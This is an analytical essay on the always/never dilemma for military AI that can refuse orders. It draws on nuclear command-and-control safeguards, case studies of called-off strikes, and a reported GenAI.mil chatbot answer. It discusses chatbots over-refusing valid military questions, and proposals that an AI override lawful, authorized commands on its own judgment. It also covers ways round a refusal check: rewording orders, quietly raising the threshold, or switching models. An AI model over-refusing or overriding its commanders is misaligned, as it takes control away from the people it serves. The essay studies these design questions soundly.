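# The always/never dilemma in military AI that can refuse orders

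## The always/never requirement and weapons that can refuse

The always/never dilemma is the conflict between making a weapon always work when properly ordered and making sure it never works otherwise. The term comes from the study of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to keep its nuclear weapons ready and to prevent accidental detonation and unauthorized use. The same conflict arises with military AI systems that can refuse orders. Such a system should carry out every proper order and no improper one, but adjustments that make it refuse fewer proper orders usually make it obey more improper ones.

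### The nuclear requirement

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, states that once the president has given authorization, a nuclear weapon must "always detonate on an intended target" and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". Nuclear surety is the US programme of design, procedure and inspection that keeps the weapons safe, secure and under control. The handbook has no legal force. A notice in the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* describes it as "neither authoritative nor directive" and refers readers to the statutes and directives for the binding rules.

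The two halves of the always/never requirement call for different engineering. Reliability, as the department uses the word, is the probability that a weapon performs as its design and military purpose require. Safety concerns how things fail. A safe warhead must stay inert in a crashed aircraft or a burning truck, even if nobody is there to intervene, and making it more reliable doesn't help with that. Designers add barriers that keep the weapon inoperable until it receives the right signals. But each barrier must also open when the weapon is used, which adds another way for it to fail, and the department acknowledges that designers trade safety features against performance.

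Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave the problem its name. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained the reason for each requirement. The weapons must always be usable because an adversary that believes a clever first strike could paralyse the American arsenal has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. They must never be used by accident or without authority because even one detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilization.

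It is a dilemma because measures that help one side can damage the other. Feaver's example is pre-delegation, giving lower-ranking commanders the authority and the means to launch. This spoils an enemy's plans for a first strike but raises the chance that someone launches without permission or in confusion. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that an enemy can more easily destroy or disable weapons that are kept disconnected and covered in safeguards. Feaver saw no single best balance and warned against ever treating the problem as solved. But he didn't think every gain on one side required a loss on the other, and said earlier generations had found improvements that left the dilemma no worse.

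Scott Sagan, another political scientist, thought politicians had asked the military commands to do the impossible. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he credits the phrase to Feaver and lists the demands. The commands had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States. They also had to do this without ever having a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that they performed worse than people knew at the time and better than anyone should have expected. He attributed the failures to limits on how safe any organisation can be, rather than to incompetence. This is a reason to expect some errors of both kinds from any system under the same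 two demands.

### Four outcomes and two errors

For an AI system that can decline orders, the question is which orders it carries out. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The system obeys | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The order is lawful and authorized** | Correct compliance | Wrongful refusal |
| **The order is unlawful or unauthorized** | Wrongful compliance | Correct refusal |

A system that wrongly refuses an order fails the "always" requirement, and one that wrongly complies fails the "never" requirement. Designers can eliminate wrongful refusal by building a system that obeys every order, or wrongful compliance by building one that refuses every order, but either choice leaves the other error unchecked. A system that refuses everything is trivial to build because, as Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, it need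 only ignore its users. A useful system lies somewhere between these extremes, and its designers choose where. They can reduce both errors together only by making the system better at telling proper orders from improper ones.

For the same reason, the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military questions, includes a "False Refusal Rate", the percentage of questions valid under military doctrine that a model declines to answer because of its safety filters. A model that answered every question, including requests for help with a massacre, would score zero, the best possible result.

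Some failures to act fall outside the table. Slavkovik and colleagues sort a machine's reasons for non-compliance into feasibility, safety, norms and efficiency. Refusal in the military sense requires a rule or judgment that stops the machine from acting. A drone that turns back because it lacks the fuel to continue is limited by feasibility and has not refused.

### From hardware to judgment

Feaver divides nuclear control into hardware, software and "wetware", meaning people. The hardware includes devices that block the firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. By software he means the rules and procedures, such as those that settle who holds the codes. A code either matches or it doesn't, but Feaver leaves it to the people in the chain of command to judge whether an authentic order is also legal, and their training tells them to refuse illegal orders. Engineers could have removed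 those people from the launch sequence decades ago. He says every generation of strategic leaders has understood that this would be foolhardy, since people bring risks but can also reduce them.

An AI system that can refuse takes over part of the work that Feaver assigned to wetware. This changes the dilemma, because entering a code cannot establish that an attack is legal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes it. Whether an attack meets those requirements depends on who is near the target and how much military value destroying it would have at that moment. Software can estimate this only with some uncertainty, so someone has to decide in advance how much doubt is enough to stop the attack.

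Human soldiers mostly face an easier version of the task. US military law presumes orders are lawful unless they are clearly unlawful, according to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), so a private need only recognise the obvious cases. A machine that refuses in less obvious cases would be doing something armies do not generally ask of their own troops.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel uses the term "agentic refusal" for cases where a computerized system rejects or departs from an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal. He reports that many people welcome the idea. Amnesty International, for example, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel worries that a commander whom a machine stops from breaking the law has not followed the law, because the machine has taken away the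 chance to choose, and that the more closely its refusals match the law, the less the commander has left to do. He grants that the practical results may look exactly the same. So the objection gives little guidance on how readily a system should refuse, but it is a good reason not to count the machine's refusal as the commander's own compliance.

Feaver's testimony also warns of a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who still have a job to do find ways around tight controls imposed by higher levels of command, often without their superiors' knowledge. Crews whose drone kept refusing good orders would have the same incentive, and they might learn to word their orders to avoid triggering a refusal. The drone would then stop refusing unlawful orders as well as lawful ones.

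Commanders might instead have an open right to override. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal made on legal grounds, provided that the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it. They would not allow an override that endangers bystanders, who never agreed to the risk. An order to fire into a crowd is illegal and also endangers bystanders, so the first rule would permit an override and the second would forbid it. This conflict seldom matters much in their examples of household robots, taxis and nurses' assistants, but it would come up constantly in an armed system.

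### Unlawful, unauthorized and mistaken

An unauthorized order comes from someone who is not entitled to give it, such as an intruder with a stolen code. The attack it calls for may be lawful in itself.

An order can be unlawful even when it comes from someone with the authority to give it, so checking the sender's identity is not enough to catch unlawful orders. A Lawfare article discusses a reported order by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to spare no survivors of an attack. Lawyers call this giving "no quarter", and the law of armed conflict forbids it. The article concludes that, if the report is right, the admiral who received the order should have disobeyed it.

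A lawful order can also rest on wrong facts. The commander has the authority and has taken the precautions the law requires, but is wrong about what is inside the building. Such a mistaken strike can kill civilians without anyone having broken the law, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the commander skipped feasible checks, the attack may be unlawful, so the line between mistaken and unlawful strikes is not always clear.

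Whether an order comes from a legitimate authority and whether it is legal are separate questions, though people often confuse them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains Feaver's dilemma as a demand that weapons launch when a "legitimate authority" orders it and never without a "legal order", as though the two phrases described one test. Feaver kept them apart when he asked whether the chain of command would recognise an authenticated order "as also being legal". A machine would need information about the sender to judge authority and about the attack to judge legality.

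Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, propose that a military AI should reject a command, even one that complies with humanitarian law, if the system finds human error behind it, including motives such as revenge or self-preservation. Strictly, that is wrongful refusal, since the order was lawful and authorized, but it might save everyone in a building targeted by mistake. A designer who wants this protection would do better to build it as a separate check on the facts, with its own rules and records, because otherwise each intelligence error the system catches will be recorded as disobedience.

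### One drone, out of contact

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes situations in which a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Suppose a commander with full authority orders a drone to destroy an ammunition truck at the edge of a village. While the drone is on its way, the enemy jams its radio link. When the drone arrives, its camera picks up a dozen people around the truck whom the order did not mention.

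The sender clearly has authority to give the order, but carrying it out may no longer be lawful. The presence of civilians doesn't settle that, because the proportionality rule forbids an attack only if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the twelve are villagers and the truck holds a few crates of rifle rounds, firing is probably wrongful compliance. If it holds rockets that the enemy is about to fire at a town, the strike may well be lawful, and people in the town may die because the drone held back. If the twelve are soldiers unloading crates and the drone's software has mislabelled them, holding fire is again a wrongful refusal. If the truck is a water tanker that an analyst misidentified that morning, firing is a mistaken strike, even though the order looked sound to everyone who handled it.

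With a working radio, the drone could defer, which means passing a doubtful case to a human. It would send its pictures home and wait for an answer. Without the link, it can circle until its fuel runs low, and then it has to strike or leave. Its commander authorizes force in advance without knowing exactly when and how it will be used. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes this position in connection with nuclear pre-delegation under President Eisenhower.

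### Weapons, decision aids and chatbots

When the drone aborts, its refusal takes effect in the physical world, perhaps within seconds, and often nobody can reverse it in time. The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego described the directive as ensuring that these weapons "allow for termination". The phrase does not specify who does the terminating. A weapon could let its operator call it off without being able to break off when its operator wants it to continue, or the reverse. The directive is being revised, after a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what he would do to limit the risks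 if the new version curtailed human judgment over the use of force.

A decision aid helps staff find and rank targets, and it refuses by declining to nominate one. Whether staff notice the refusal depends largely on who starts the process. If an analyst asks about a particular building and the software declines, the analyst knows and can examine the building directly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although an official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. When the software draws up the list itself, it can leave out a target that nobody has given an order about, and staff may never learn that there was a refusal to overrule.

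A chatbot's refusal withholds only information. An officer who asks one about the rules of engagement and is refused can usually open the manual, so the only harm is often a delay. The refusal may also have nothing to do with law. *ARMOR 2025* found that models declined valid questions, apparently because of terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent", which are ordinary military vocabulary. A high refusal rate in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how a weapon would behave. Harm from a chatbot's wrong answer is also harder to trace than harm from a weapon, since a person still has to act on the answer.

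Each of these systems needs a refusal threshold, the estimated probability of unlawfulness above which it refuses. Whoever sets the threshold must first decide whether the system checks the sender's authority, the legality of the act, or both. They must then determine how much harm each kind of error would do, what the law presumes in cases of doubt, and how killing wrongly compares morally with failing to protect. With those answers they can compute a threshold, but they still need to test it against the errors that real models make and adjust it for the mission. After that, they must keep the threshold from drifting once the system is in service and settle who has the right to change it.

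## Authorization checks and legality judgments

Designers deciding what a system should check can draw on decades of experience verifying that orders are authorized, much of it from nuclear weapons. Less of that experience applies to judging whether orders are legal than one might expect from the use of "always" and "never" in both cases.

### How a warhead tells an order from an accident

Lightning or a short circuit in a burning aircraft might set off a warhead in storage or transport if enough energy reached its firing components. Designers therefore put those components behind a barrier with gateways that admit only the proper signals.

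The Department of Defense calls these gateways strong links and compares them to combination locks. Each opens only for one pattern of long and short pulses, which engineers check against signals that occur in nature. Any other pattern locks the link in its safe state. Modern rules call for two independent strong links. One responds to human intent, and a person has to enter its pattern because the weapon may not store it. The other responds to the weapon's surroundings, using sensors such as accelerometers to check that the warhead is in flight, for example that it has left and reentered the atmosphere as a ballistic missile would.

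A severe enough fire could still destroy the barrier, so designers add weak links. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, but it fails under less heat or shock than a strong link can withstand. Ideally the two sit side by side so that they are exposed to the same fire, and the weak link fails first, leaving the weapon inert.

Permissive action links, which stay locked until someone enters the right code, protect against unauthorized use rather than accidents. On missiles, according to War on the Rocks, staff unlock the links before fitting the warheads, and missile crews depend instead on a launch code sent from outside. The two-person rule requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice the other doing something wrong.

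The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, sets numerical limits on accidental detonation:

- In normal conditions, which include everyday handling, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
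- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The limits for normal and abnormal conditions apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. A thousand weapons that just met the limit for normal conditions would together have about one chance in a million of detonating prematurely. The public standards on deliberate misuse set no numerical limits. They call for measures to "prevent" misuse, although, according to the order, nobody can guarantee absolute prevention. A classified attachment contains further requirements.

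Each device can also stop a weapon that ought to work. A strong link may stick, or a crew member may enter the wrong pattern and lock it. A weak link may fail under less stress than it should. If a missile strays from its expected path, the trajectory sensor keeps the warhead inert even if the launch was authorized. A permissive action link requires a code to arrive, and the two-person rule requires a second person for access. These risks add up. If each of two strong links hypothetically opened correctly 999 times in 1,000, the pair would do so about 998 times. Codes also take work to maintain. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force changes its Minuteman launch codes every year, which can take up to 20 hours at a site.

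The armed forces try to measure the "always" side too. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes one measure, the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and take every step needed to commit the weapon. A crew that refused a launch order because it thought the order was illegal would lower that probability, just as a broken receiver would.

The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires periodic reviews of both failures, which it calls "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use". But it defines denial as an unauthorized act that stops a weapon from working, such as sabotage. An AI system that wrongly refused an order while running as its designers intended wouldn't count as denial, because nobody would have done anything unauthorized. A military that wants to track wrongful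 refusals will need a new category for them.

### The Minuteman zeros

A code protects very little if everyone knows it. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that this was once true of Minuteman, the land-based missile central to the American deterrent. He wrote that before 1977 crews had to set a panel in the launch control centre to 00000000 before turning their keys, and that they all knew the number.

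After press reports revived the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The military replied that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) quoted the denial in a written rebuttal and stood by the claim. His account carries considerable weight because it is specific and he did the job, but he is one former officer contradicting the institution that holds the records, and the dispute remains open.

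If Blair was right, the locks were installed and working but did nothing to stop a crew from launching without permission. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that the perceived need for readily usable weapons had overridden concern for their safety. A legality check in an AI system would be at least as easy to neutralise. An administrator could leave it running but raise the refusal threshold until no order triggered a refusal. Inspectors should therefore check the threshold and test the system with orders it ought to refuse before crediting it with a legality check.

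### Where the comparison breaks down

When the president orders a nuclear strike, a duty officer reads out a sequence of letters and the president answers from a card. According to War on the Rocks, a match counts as proof that the order is genuine. A thief with the card would pass this test, and a president who had lost it would fail, so authorization checks can make both kinds of error. These errors have different causes, so people can reduce them separately. Guarding the card better makes theft harder, while a clearer telephone line helps the real president get through. Similarly, a more distinctive pulse pattern makes a strong link less likely to open by accident without making it more likely to stick.

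Legality judgments don't give designers such a clear separation. The drone circling over the ammunition truck has pictures to interpret instead of a match or mismatch, and its software might estimate from them a 30% chance that firing would be unlawful. If the estimates are accurate, 100 cases that score 30% will contain about 30 unlawful strikes and 70 lawful ones. A threshold of 20% stops all 100, and a threshold of 40% allows all 100. No threshold can stop only the unlawful strikes, because all 100 have the same score. Distinguishing them would require better sensors or better judgment.

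Adding a second check doesn't remove the trade-off between stopping unlawful orders and allowing lawful ones. The Department of Energy requires two independent measures against every credible route to an unintended detonation, and two checks can help with legality as well. Suppose a military lawyer and an AI system each miss 10% of unlawful orders and wrongly block 5% of lawful ones, and either can stop an attack. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of unlawful orders get past both, but together they block nearly 10% of lawful ones. Assuming independence is also optimistic. A strong link that responds to a human signal and one that senses flight depend on quite different things, whereas the lawyer and the software will often rely on the same information, including the same bad intelligence. If they miss the same unlawful orders, the second check catches nothing extra.

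The very low error rates expected of warheads also don't carry over to legality judgments. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an error. Warhead designers can rely on physics instead, because they know how lightning affects a circuit. Nobody has a comparable theory of what civilians around a truck look like from the air, and lawyers would disagree about the right answer in many test cases.

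### Should a machine judge legality at all?

Grimal and Pollard think the law will not let a cautious designer build a system that only checks authority and leaves legal judgments to people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. Humans make mistakes, and a machine that kept re-checking the target and the likely civilian harm would catch some of them. Grimal and Pollard therefore argue that future commanders will have to use such machines as part of their duty to take precautions, and will have to respect a machine's decision not to follow an order. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's error. To keep the machine from adding confusion, they would split its work among several independent systems, each making a single determination.

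Most of this argument is persuasive if the machines are good enough, but the final step doesn't follow, because a duty to use a warning system doesn't imply a duty to obey it. A commander who gets a warning, looks again and goes ahead has taken the precaution. For the machine's judgment to bind the commander, it would have to be right more often than the commander's when the two disagree, which is a harder test than being right more often overall.

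The anti-stall comparison is also weaker than it looks. A sensor can measure the angle of a wing, yet a malfunctioning anti-stall system still led to the grounding of Boeing's whole 737 Max fleet in 2019, as Grimal and Pollard acknowledge. Applying law is much harder to automate. In *LAWS and the Law*, written at West Point, Schieman names three obstacles: there are many kinds of legal rules, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them requires what he calls global reasoning. Today's language models handle shifting meanings far better than older software did, so that obstacle has shrunk. Global reasoning, if it means drawing on any relevant information, is still a problem for a drone whose only information comes from its camera and its briefing.

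Grimal and Pollard apply their proposal to its most extreme case, a machine that refuses a nuclear launch, and work through four scenarios with an additional test to safeguard the decision. The argument for refusal is in one respect strongest here, because nobody can recall a mistaken launch and the harm would be enormous. But their revenge filter would also apply, and retaliation after a nuclear attack can look much like revenge. An enemy who expected the machine to refuse would have less to fear from striking first, which is the danger the "always" requirement is meant to prevent. Using the filter in a nuclear arsenal could therefore make war more likely, even if it might be a reasonable safeguard on a drone.

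Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if they follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on legitimate targets but doesn't require them, so a soldier who could lawfully shoot a sleeping conscript may decide not to. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom to hold back fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war, and they fear that machines will use force to the full extent the law allows. They find some support in the law of armed conflict for legally requiring human control, and more in human rights law.

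The best reply is that this objection applies to machines that attack, and a machine with a veto doesn't have to be able to attack. If a human must order each strike, the human can still show mercy, and the machine only adds another chance that nobody fires. Heller (2023) complains more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that humans will remain part of these systems, but that their role and agency will probably change, and that war fought this way is likely to be less humane. That seems right about the drone out of radio contact, where no human is present to hold back. It may also apply to decision aids. Shany and Shereshevsky note the worry that people defer too readily to machine recommendations, and a busy officer could easily come to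 treat the lack of a refusal as approval to fire.

Holland Michel objects that a commander whom the machine has stopped hasn't followed the law. He calls the commander's conduct "some third thing", neither quite compliance nor quite noncompliance. He also expects it to make the standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully harder to meet in practice.

But most of the time the machine won't step in. A driver who keeps to the speed limit out of respect for the law has complied with it, even if the car would have refused to go faster. The same is true of a commander who orders a lawful strike because it is lawful, whatever the machine would have done with a different order. A commander whose unlawful order is refused has still tried to break the law and can be held responsible for the attempt. The refusal only stops the order from being carried out, and the interests of the people who would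 have been bombed outweigh the commander's interest in having a free choice. Holland Michel's worry is strongest as a prediction about habits. If commanders stop thinking about legality because they expect the software to catch their mistakes, only the software's check remains. In the example of the lawyer and the AI, the share of unlawful orders that get through would rise from 1% back to 10%.

### GenAI.mil and the boat survivors

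In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, unveiled GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for military personnel that ran on Google's Gemini model. Straight Arrow News' *The military’s new AI says ‘hypothetical’ boat strike scenario ‘unambiguously illegal’* reports that an image soon appeared on a Reddit forum about the Air Force. The image seemed to show a user asking about a commander who orders a missile strike on a suspected drug boat, sees two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and orders a second strike to kill them. The chatbot apparently replied that the order to kill the survivors was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it.

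The scenario closely resembled a real American strike of 2 September 2025. Hegseth has denied ordering the second attack and said that Admiral Frank Bradley gave the order.

The only sources are the Reddit image and one anonymous member of the military, who told the outlet that a similar prompt had produced a similar answer. The Pentagon didn't reply to a request for comment. The second attempt makes a forgery less likely, but two answers are little evidence of how often the chatbot would respond this way or how much its response depends on the prompt's wording.

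Even if the report is accurate, the chatbot had an easy task. The user supplied the facts, including that the men were survivors clinging to wreckage, so it only had to match them to a well-known rule. A drone would have to establish those facts from its own sensors. The chatbot also didn't refuse anything, because nobody had asked it to carry out or help with an attack. An officer who wanted a different answer could describe the same men as fighters trying to recover their cargo, or try another model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the two additions on 31 August 2026. If the models' answers differ, choosing a model becomes an informal way of choosing a threshold.

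### Choosing the checks

A code check has few drawbacks compared with a legality judgment, and every armed system should include one. The two should stay separate, so that relaxing the refusal threshold doesn't also make the system easier for an intruder to use.

Fixed rules, such as a ban on firing outside a marked area, fall between codes and judgment. The Department of Energy tells its staff to eliminate a hazard where they can before relying on devices or procedures to contain it, and a military can do something similar by limiting the mission. A drone that may attack only warships in a closed stretch of sea has far fewer legal judgments to make than one hunting trucks near villages. But fixed rules don't adapt to circumstances, so a ban on firing within 500 metres of a school also protects a rocket launcher that the enemy parks beside it.

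| Means of checking | Questions it can answer | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Does the order carry a valid code? Has anyone altered it on the way? Have two people confirmed it? | An intruder has a valid code, or a genuine code fails to arrive |
| **Fixed rule** | Is the target inside the permitted area? Is it on a list of protected sites? Has an officer of the required rank approved? | The map or list is out of date, or the rule suits the case badly |
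| **Judgment only** | Are the people nearby civilians? Has an enemy fighter surrendered? Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? Has the commander done enough to verify the target? | The evidence misleads the system, or it weighs the evidence badly; fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |

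## What missed lawful strikes have cost

When a system wrongly refuses a strike, the target survives. Measuring the loss means estimating what would have happened if the system had fired, and armed forces have no long record of machines refusing orders. The nearest evidence comes from strikes that people called off, withheld or scaled down. In most of these cases, the people who held back had the authority to order the strike, so nobody refused an order. But the target still survived, so these cases are a fair guide to the size of the loss.

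The estimated harm from missing a strike depends on how likely the weapon was to hit, whether anyone could have found the target again in time, and how much later harm the strike would have prevented. That later harm is easy to overstate, since other people might have done it anyway. The harm the strike would have done to bystanders also has to be subtracted. For now, every death counts the same, setting aside any moral difference between killing people and letting them die. If the strike would have been unlawful, refusing it was not an error.

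### Bin Laden in 1998 and 1999

In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, American ships fired cruise missiles at Afghan camps where the CIA expected to find Osama bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission reported that the missiles killed 20 to 30 people there and probably missed him by a few hours.

In December 1998, intelligence indicated that Osama bin Laden would spend the night in a house in Kandahar. A CIA officer in the field urged an immediate attack. General Anthony Zinni, the regional commander, predicted that a strike would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders, while an intelligence officer on the Joint Staff estimated half as many. Senior officials thought the information only half reliable and decided not to recommend a strike. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit wrote that he was sure they would regret not striking. But later intelligence suggested that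 bin Laden had left before the missiles would have landed, so a strike would probably have hit a crowded district without killing him.

In February 1999 the CIA tracked Osama bin Laden to a hunting camp in the desert, where missiles would have endangered fewer people. It couldn't determine exactly where he was staying, and officials feared killing a prince from the United Arab Emirates who might be with him or nearby. Bin Laden apparently left within days. The CIA's lead officer in the field still considered this a lost opportunity when the 9/11 Commission wrote its report. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the Commission that the intelligence was dubious.

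*Searching for Fresh Options*, a section of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes May 1999 as perhaps the last chance to hit Osama bin Laden with missiles before the attacks of 2001, and most likely the best. Informants followed him around Kandahar for five days and nights, and the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit counted three chances in 36 hours. Accounts differ on why nobody fired. One military officer recalled hearing that George Tenet, the CIA director, had given the intelligence a 50-50 chance of being right. Tenet remembered little except a single uncorroborated source and a risk to bystanders. Faulty intelligence had also just led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which may have made everyone more cautious. Officials did not actively consider another missile strike on bin Laden until September 2001.

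The Clinton administration held that killing someone who posed an imminent threat was self-defence under the law of armed conflict. On that view bin Laden was a lawful target, but a strike on him could still have been disproportionate. The December strike looks doubtful because 100 to 300 people were likely to be killed or hurt and there was about an even chance that he wasn't there. The February strike is easier to defend. The May strike is the best candidate for a missed lawful strike that had serious consequences, although the Commission's account of it gives no estimate of the bystanders at risk.

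### The May 1999 decision in numbers

Multiplying the chances together gives a rough figure for the lives a strike would have saved. The table shows this calculation twice, first with what officials could have believed in May 1999 and then with what is known now.

| | As it looked in May 1999 | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that bin Laden was there | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the missiles would kill him if he was | 80% | 80% |
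| Chance that no later opportunity would come in time | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that his death would prevent the later attack | 30% | 30% |
| Deaths in that attack | 500 | 3,000 |
| **Expected lives saved by firing** | **30** | **360** |
| Bystanders the strike would kill | 50 | 50 |
| **Net lives lost by not firing** | **−20** | **310** |

The 50% in the first row is Tenet's reported estimate. The 500 is based on a White House staff member's statement to the Commission that officials thought the threat could cause hundreds of casualties, not thousands. The 3,000 is roughly the death toll of 11 September 2001. The 80%, the 30%, the 50 bystanders and the even chance of another opportunity are assumptions for illustration.

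On these numbers, holding fire was the better choice in May 1999 but a terrible one in retrospect, even though both columns use the same intelligence about where bin Laden was. The 30% is the least certain input, because nobody knows whether the plot would have gone ahead without him. With hindsight, that uncertainty hardly matters, since any figure above about 4% favours firing. In the first column, the figure would have to exceed 50% to favour firing.

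A designer should work from the first column, because a system deciding whether to fire won't have the second. But the first column is also flawed, because it uses a single guess about the size of the attack. Officials had reason to allow for something much worse, since bin Laden had reportedly spoken of wanting at least 10,000 casualties. If an attack that kills 3,000 people is given a one-in-five chance, the expected toll doubles to 1,000. Firing then saves 60 lives and takes 50, which reverses the column's result.

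The table also omits the effects of strikes that miss. President Clinton and his national security adviser worried that attacks that failed to kill bin Laden would raise his standing and bring him recruits. If they were right, both columns make the case for firing look stronger than it was.

### Finding the target again

A refused strike does much less harm if someone can carry it out a month later. For example, *Do Targeted Killings Work?* (Byman 2006) reports that Israel called off eight attempts to kill Salah Shehada, a senior Hamas leader, because his daughter was with him. In his last two years he directed up to 52 operations that killed 236 people, or about ten a month. Each month of delay led to about ten deaths if killing him would have stopped all the attacks, or about two if his deputies would have continued the killing at 80% of that rate.

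Waiting didn't lead to a strike that spared civilians, either. In July 2002 Israeli intelligence concluded that Shehada would be in a building with no innocent people nearby, and an aircraft dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on it. The intelligence was incomplete, and the bomb killed him and at least 14 civilians, including his daughter and eight other children.

Fear of repeating this shaped the next big decision, on 6 September 2003, when eight Hamas leaders met for lunch in a house in a crowded part of Gaza. The American Spectator's *Israel's Debate Over Targeted Killings* reports that the air force advised that a half-ton bomb wouldn't be enough to kill them, while a one-ton bomb would wreck the apartment building next door, which housed dozens of families. Avi Dichter, head of the Shin Bet security service, wanted to use the one-ton bomb, but the military chief of staff, Moshe Yaalon, wanted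 to abort. The Forward's *Hawks and Doves* quotes Dichter's warning that "if we miss this opportunity, more Israelis will die".

They compromised on a quarter-ton bomb aimed at the top floor, where closed curtains suggested the meeting was taking place. The leaders were on the ground floor. The New York Sun's *Israel Faces ‘Tragic Dilemma’ Over Targeted Killing* reports that the bomb destroyed only the third floor. All eight leaders survived, as did the host's wife and four children on the second floor, and 12 neighbours were hurt. Dan Halutz, who then led the air force, claimed a 90% success rate for the 80 to 100 targeted killings he supervised. That overall rate wouldn't have helped much in judging the odds of this strike, which used a light bomb and relied on a guess about where the leaders were.

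Lawyers could have argued either way about whether the one-ton bomb was lawful. A meeting of the enemy's leadership is a very valuable target, but dozens of families lived next door. The smaller bomb was easier to defend. The survivors went on to plot more attacks, as Dichter had feared. Israel killed two of them in separate strikes in 2004, according to The Jerusalem Post, which judged four years after the meeting that the conflict had stayed much the same. So using the smaller bomb probably led to some Israeli deaths, but far fewer than the total killed in later Hamas attacks.

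Attackers also got a second chance at a more recent target, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June 2025 Israel told President Trump that it had a chance to kill Khamenei, and Trump rejected the plan, two US officials told Reuters (*US officials say Trump vetoed Israeli plan to kill Iran's Khamenei*, The Express Tribune, 2025). One official said the reason was that Iran hadn't yet killed an American, while Newsday attributes the decision to fear of destabilizing the region. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, dismissed the report as false. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, a joint US and Israeli attack killed Khamenei, according to an announcement by Trump reported by Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues (2026).

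As commander-in-chief in a war already under way, Khamenei was arguably a lawful target in June 2025, though the legality of that war is a separate dispute. If the strike would have been lawful, the harm from vetoing it is limited to what his death would have prevented over the next eight months, and doesn't include everything Iran might have done under him for the rest of his life. Nobody can measure that harm with any confidence.

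Bin Laden, by contrast, changed where he slept unpredictably after the 1998 missile strikes, and the CIA could rarely predict where he would be next. The harm from a refusal depends at least as much on whether the target can move and hide as on the target's importance. A ship facing an incoming missile, as USS Stark did in 1987, has no later opportunity to stop it.

### Lawful strikes that other rules forbid

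In July 2006 a US drone over southern Afghanistan filmed rows of Taliban fighters standing in a cemetery. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reports that NBC, which published the picture, counted 190 fighters. NBC said officers wanted to attack, but their rules of engagement, the military's orders on when its forces may fire, barred attacks in cemeteries. The US command confirmed it had decided against a strike and said the men were probably burying comrades, but it gave no official reason. An unnamed military official cited the cemetery and the burial as reasons, according to Space Daily's *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO*.

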